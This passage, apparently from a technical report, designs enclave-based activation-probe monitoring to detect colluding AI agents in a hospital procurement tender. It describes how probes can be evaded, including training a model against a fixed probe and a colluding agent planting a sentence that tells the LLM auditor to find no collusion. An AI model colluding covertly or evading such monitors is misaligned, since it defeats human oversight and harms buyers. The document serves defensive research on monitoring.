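The monitor can't send one probe to everybody, because a probe trained on one model generally fails on an unrelated one, even if their vectors have the same length. Suppose that collusion raises the first number in model A's vectors and the third in model B's:

| | Honest agent | Colluding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Model B | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |

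A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) separates the agents on model A, scoring them 0 and 2, but not on model B, where it scores both 2.

Rose and colleagues applied a probe for Qwen3 to GPT-OSS 120B. The probe had 5,120 numbers, but GPT-OSS 120B's vectors have only 2,880, so the researchers cut off the excess. The best method scored 0.74, but only four agents had colluded, and the researchers call the test exploratory.

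Kaur and colleagues translate between models by training adapters that convert one model's vectors into another's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each vector by its similarity to the vectors for a fixed set of reference texts. With 500 reference texts, every model's vector becomes a list of 500 similarities, so the results would not reveal the original length of a closed model's vectors. But both methods need activations from every model they cover.

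Each provider therefore has to let the monitor train probes as well as run them, because otherwise the monitor would have no probe to run. The monitor could train and test each probe on labelled negotiations inside the provider's enclave, as in Pour Demain's design. As in Mohsin and Rahman's work, the labelled set should include agents that refuse to collude and agents that coordinate for honest reasons, such as two suppliers arranging a shared delivery.

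### Three ways to arrange the access

| | Each provider runs the probe in its own enclave | A neutral operator hosts all the models | The monitor receives activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | The monitor sees scores. Each provider sees only its own model's internals. | The monitor sees the agreed results. The operator stores all the weights, encrypted. | The monitor sees the vectors, and possibly the agents' private instructions. |
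| What the enclaves attest, and to whom | To the monitor: which model and probe ran. To the provider: that only the agreed code ran. | To the providers: the operator's software, before they release their keys. To the monitor: which models and probes ran. | To the monitor: which model produced the vectors. To the providers: what the monitor's own enclave does with them. |
| Added delay | About two seconds per message, if the agents wait for scores | From about a tenth longer to nearly five times as long, depending on the software | As in the first arrangement, plus a short transfer |
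| If one provider refuses | The monitor loses one agent's scores. | The hospital has to replace the model or run it elsewhere. | The monitor loses one agent's vectors. |

The two-second estimate assumes that provider B leaves its commercial service unchanged and has a separate enclave read each finished message. Reading is often three to five times as fast as writing, so a message that took six seconds to write would take 1.2 to 2 seconds to read, or 1.6 to 2.7 seconds if the enclave added a third to the reading time, as it did in Pour Demain's test. That delay is acceptable in a glove tender. The agents could also continue without waiting for the scores, as long as the monitor received them before the contract was awarded. Provider B would still need to prove that the enclave ran the same model that wrote the message.

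With a neutral operator, the monitored models are the ones in use, so this gap disappears. The monitor's code can also translate the agents' activations into a common form and compare them directly. On the blackjack games with GPT-OSS, comparing activations scored 0.99, while the best probe scored 0.74. But two competing providers would have to put their weights in a building that neither controls, and anyone who broke the enclaves there could take both models.

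Sending activations to the monitor gives it the most freedom, since it can try new probes without asking anyone. This takes little bandwidth, because the probes of Rose and colleagues use only the vector at the end of each message, which is about 16 kilobytes for a model with a width of 8,192. But Supplier B's instructions to its agent probably include its reserve price, the lowest it will accept, and the attacks described earlier can recover such text from activations. To rule this out, the monitor would have to process the vectors in an enclave too. Both the providers and the monitor would then be running enclaves, and the activations would still leave the providers' systems.

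For the purchasing case, the first arrangement seems best. It asks the least of the closed providers and leaves their weights where they are.

The hospital hosts the open model that supplier C's agent runs on, so it could read supplier C's reserve price in the prompt before negotiating. Supplier C should insist that its agent run in an enclave whose key the hospital doesn't hold.

If provider B refuses, the monitor can still score agents A and C. It might catch A colluding with B from A's score alone, but it can no longer check whether both agents score high. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a black-box method for agents that belong to different parties, which could serve as a fallback. The hospital could also make access a condition of taking part, so that supplier B would have to choose another model. One hospital can't put much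 pressure on a large provider, but a supplier that wants the contract can easily switch models.

### Following one message

Suppose that in round 3, supplier B's agent writes: "We can hold €4.10 a box if delivery moves to March." In the first arrangement, the message goes through these steps:

1. The hospital's message system gives the text an identifier, such as gloves-17/round-3/B, and computes its hash. It sends both to the monitor.
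2. Provider B's enclave receives the conversation, with the agent's private instructions, and the identifier. It checks that the text matches the hash.
3. The model in the enclave reads the conversation. The probe takes the vector at the end of the message and computes a score, say 2.3.
4. The enclave compares 2.3 with the scores of 10,000 honest messages from earlier tenders. If 100 of them scored at least as high, the message is in the top 1%.
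5. The filter checks that the result has the agreed form. The enclave signs it together with the identifier, the text's hash, the model's hash and the probe's version, then deletes the vector.
6. The monitor checks the signature and combines the result with those for agents A and C.
7. If the combined evidence passes the agreed threshold, the monitor alerts the hospital, which postpones the award until someone has reviewed the case.

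Provider B learns little new about the negotiation, because its model already had to read the other agents' messages to reply. The monitor receives only one number with an identifier, not the message or the private instructions.

### Matching the records

The identifier has to come from one place, because the providers' clocks may disagree by more than the time between two messages. Kaur and colleagues likewise use a shared identifier, rather than timestamps, to match each private record to the public action that followed it. Timestamps are still useful for enforcing deadlines. Sequence numbers reveal missing records, and the monitor should report a missing score as missing. Otherwise a provider could hide a suspicious message by claiming that its enclave had been busy.

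An identifier also has to point to the right agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys. If supplier B used one key for all its agents, provider B couldn't tell from the key which agent wrote the message. Short-lived credentials for each running program would solve this, and Otsuka and colleagues consider the existing standards for them ready for use. Such a credential shows which program sent a message, but not on whose authority the program acted. No standard yet covers an agent that passes its task to another agent.

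### Putting the scores on one scale

A score of 2.3 may be rare for model B and ordinary for model A. The comparison with honest messages in step 4 solves this by turning each score into a p-value, the share of honest messages that score at least as high. Rose and colleagues describe how to accumulate such evidence over time. One of the formulas they give, for a p-value p, is

e = 1 / (2√p)

A message in the top 1% gets 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5. For honest messages, e averages 1. The monitor can average the three agents' values in each round and multiply the averages from round to round:

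| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 110.25 |

If all three agents are honest, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the negotiation lasts. The monitor can therefore check after every round and raise the alarm in round 3. Because the agents influence one another, the monitor can't safely multiply their values within a round, but it can safely average them.

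The guarantee holds only if each p-value is fair given the earlier rounds. An honest agent with an unusual style might score in the top 1% in every round. If its partners' values stayed at 1, the product would pass 100 in the sixth round. To prevent this, the enclave would have to compare each score with scores from honest negotiations that had looked similar up to that point. The honest examples also have to resemble the real tenders. Mohsin and Rahman found that their false-alarm guarantee stopped holding when the prompts were worded differently. Rose and colleagues haven't yet tested their version on a large scale.

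### When a provider changes its model

Provider A might update its model during a tender. Tsatsos's probes still worked after some updates, but other updates do more damage. *Relative Representations* reports that ordinary probes on a small Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (out of 100) after the model was briefly trained on when to refuse requests. Quantisation alone caused no comparable drop. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retraining the probes recovers most of the loss, because the information is usually still in the activations but in a different direction.

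After a model update, a probe can keep its AUROC and still raise too many alarms, because all the scores may shift together. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this by running the same prompts before and after the update and comparing the false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Each provider's enclave could do the same with the honest negotiations it already holds. If the rate had changed, the monitor would recalibrate, and if colluders and honest agents no longer scored differently, it would retrain the probe.

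A provider may also train its model against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained against a fixed probe escaped it by shifting its activations across the probe's boundary. Probes refitted during training turned by up to about 90 degrees to follow the change. The monitor should therefore fit a new probe for each version of the model. It should also keep its labelled negotiations secret. The providers can inspect the training code, which is generic, while the enclave holds the examples and the finished probe. A provider that attacked the enclave in its own building might still obtain them.

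### A language model as the reviewer

An alarm doesn't prove that anyone colluded, so someone has to read the agents' private instructions, which the suppliers won't want to show to each other or to the hospital. A language model in an enclave, sometimes called an auditor in a box, could read them on everyone's behalf and release only an agreed answer.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system with three parties. The prover owns private data, and the verifier has questions about it. The auditor is a language model in an enclave that reads the data and replies. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Before the audit, the prover commits to a hash of every file, so it can't change a file afterwards. The auditor and the prover sign a running record of what the auditor read and concluded. The verifier gets the answer with a signature, but no explanation.

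Rowstron tested this on the code of 21 published research projects, and each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. The system's answers about whether the code matched the paper were mostly sensible, and they were always no when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. However, supplying the wrong paper also changed 18 of the 63 answers to three other questions, such as whether the code seemed complete, even though the code was the same. Questions that call for judgement would need several runs or a human reviewer.

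The prototype only emulated an enclave and sent the code to Gemini, which ran outside the enclave. In the purchasing case, a remote model could belong to provider A or B, so the parties would need to run an open model entirely inside the enclave.

Restricting the answers doesn't fully protect the data. Each answer has four possible values and so carries two bits, which means Rowstron's limit of 40 questions releases at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a model but more than enough to reveal a reserve price. If the price lies between €3 and €6, it has about 300 possible values in cents, and the hospital could find it with nine questions like "Is it below €4.50?", halving the range each time. The suppliers would therefore have to approve the questions as well as their number.

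The agents being checked for collusion also write much of the evidence, so one could insert a sentence telling the auditor to find none. Since the auditor is an open model, a supplier could test such sentences on its own copy first. Rowstron's system doesn't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record that could expose the attempt later. Picking the auditor at random from several models would make the testing less useful.

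An accused supplier should also be able to appeal. If the auditor took "delivery moves to March" for a coded signal, supplier B could submit its factory's maintenance schedule as evidence. The provider could also rerun agent B's turn with a neutral message in place of agent A's, similar to the experiment in which Kaur and colleagues compare a bidder's choices with and without the suspicious message. If B's bid didn't change, the message probably hadn't influenced it.

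This reviewer might detect collusion ordered by a supplier better than the probes do. Mohsin and Rahman found that the probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. A model allowed to read that instruction doesn't need activations to find it. Activations remain useful for detecting collusion that no instruction mentions, but the hospital would be relying on the weaker results in that case.

### A term sheet

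The purchasing case involves two closed providers, three suppliers, the hospital and the monitor. Separate contracts between every pair of these seven parties would mean 21 documents, so one common agreement makes more sense. Most of the terms below build on the contractual controls that Hurel and colleagues list for giving outsiders access to a model. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Subject | Control listed by Hurel and colleagues | Term for the purchasing case |
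|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Access limited to the agreed evaluation | The monitor looks only for collusion over prices and awards. Any new question needs everyone's approval. |
| Data use | No collecting of data to copy a model; protection of intellectual property | Nobody trains a model on the scores. The hospital doesn't use the monitor's findings to bargain. |
| Retention | Destruction of data | Enclaves delete vectors after scoring. The monitor deletes scores after 12 months, or when a dispute ends. |
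| Notice of updates | None | Providers give ten working days' notice. They may release urgent safety fixes at once, but the monitor raises no alarms from that model until it has rechecked the probe. |
| Incident reporting | Notice of incidents and breaches | Whoever discovers a leak tells all affected parties within 24 hours. |
| Liability | Protection for good-faith research | Each party pays for leaks it causes. The monitor isn't liable for an honest false alarm. The hospital is liable if it rejects a supplier because of a score alone. |
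| Publication | Responsible disclosure | The monitor publishes alarm counts, error rates and any refusal of access, but no supplier's name. Providers have 30 working days to request specific redactions, with reasons. |
| Expiry | Access that ends on a set date; a search for dormant accounts | Logins and keys expire when the tender closes. |
| Disputes | None | An accused supplier has ten working days to request a rerun. An expert whom all parties accepted in advance decides, and the award waits. |

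Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. Their study excluded open models, but the hospital in the purchasing case hosts one, so it should take on a developer's duties for that model. Hurel and colleagues also propose checking an evaluator's security before granting access. Here the check should cover every party that holds a login. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of those companies' data. A monitor with standing access to several providers would be a similar target, so the logins should expire when each tender ends.

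Liability needs the most negotiation. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction has settled who is responsible when an autonomous agent acts outside its mandate. If two agents colluded without instructions, each supplier could blame its provider, and each provider could blame the supplier's prompt. The agreement could make suppliers liable to the hospital for their agents' bids, whatever the cause, and leave them to recover the money from a provider whose model was at fault. The signed records would help suppliers make that claim because they show which version of the model wrote each message.
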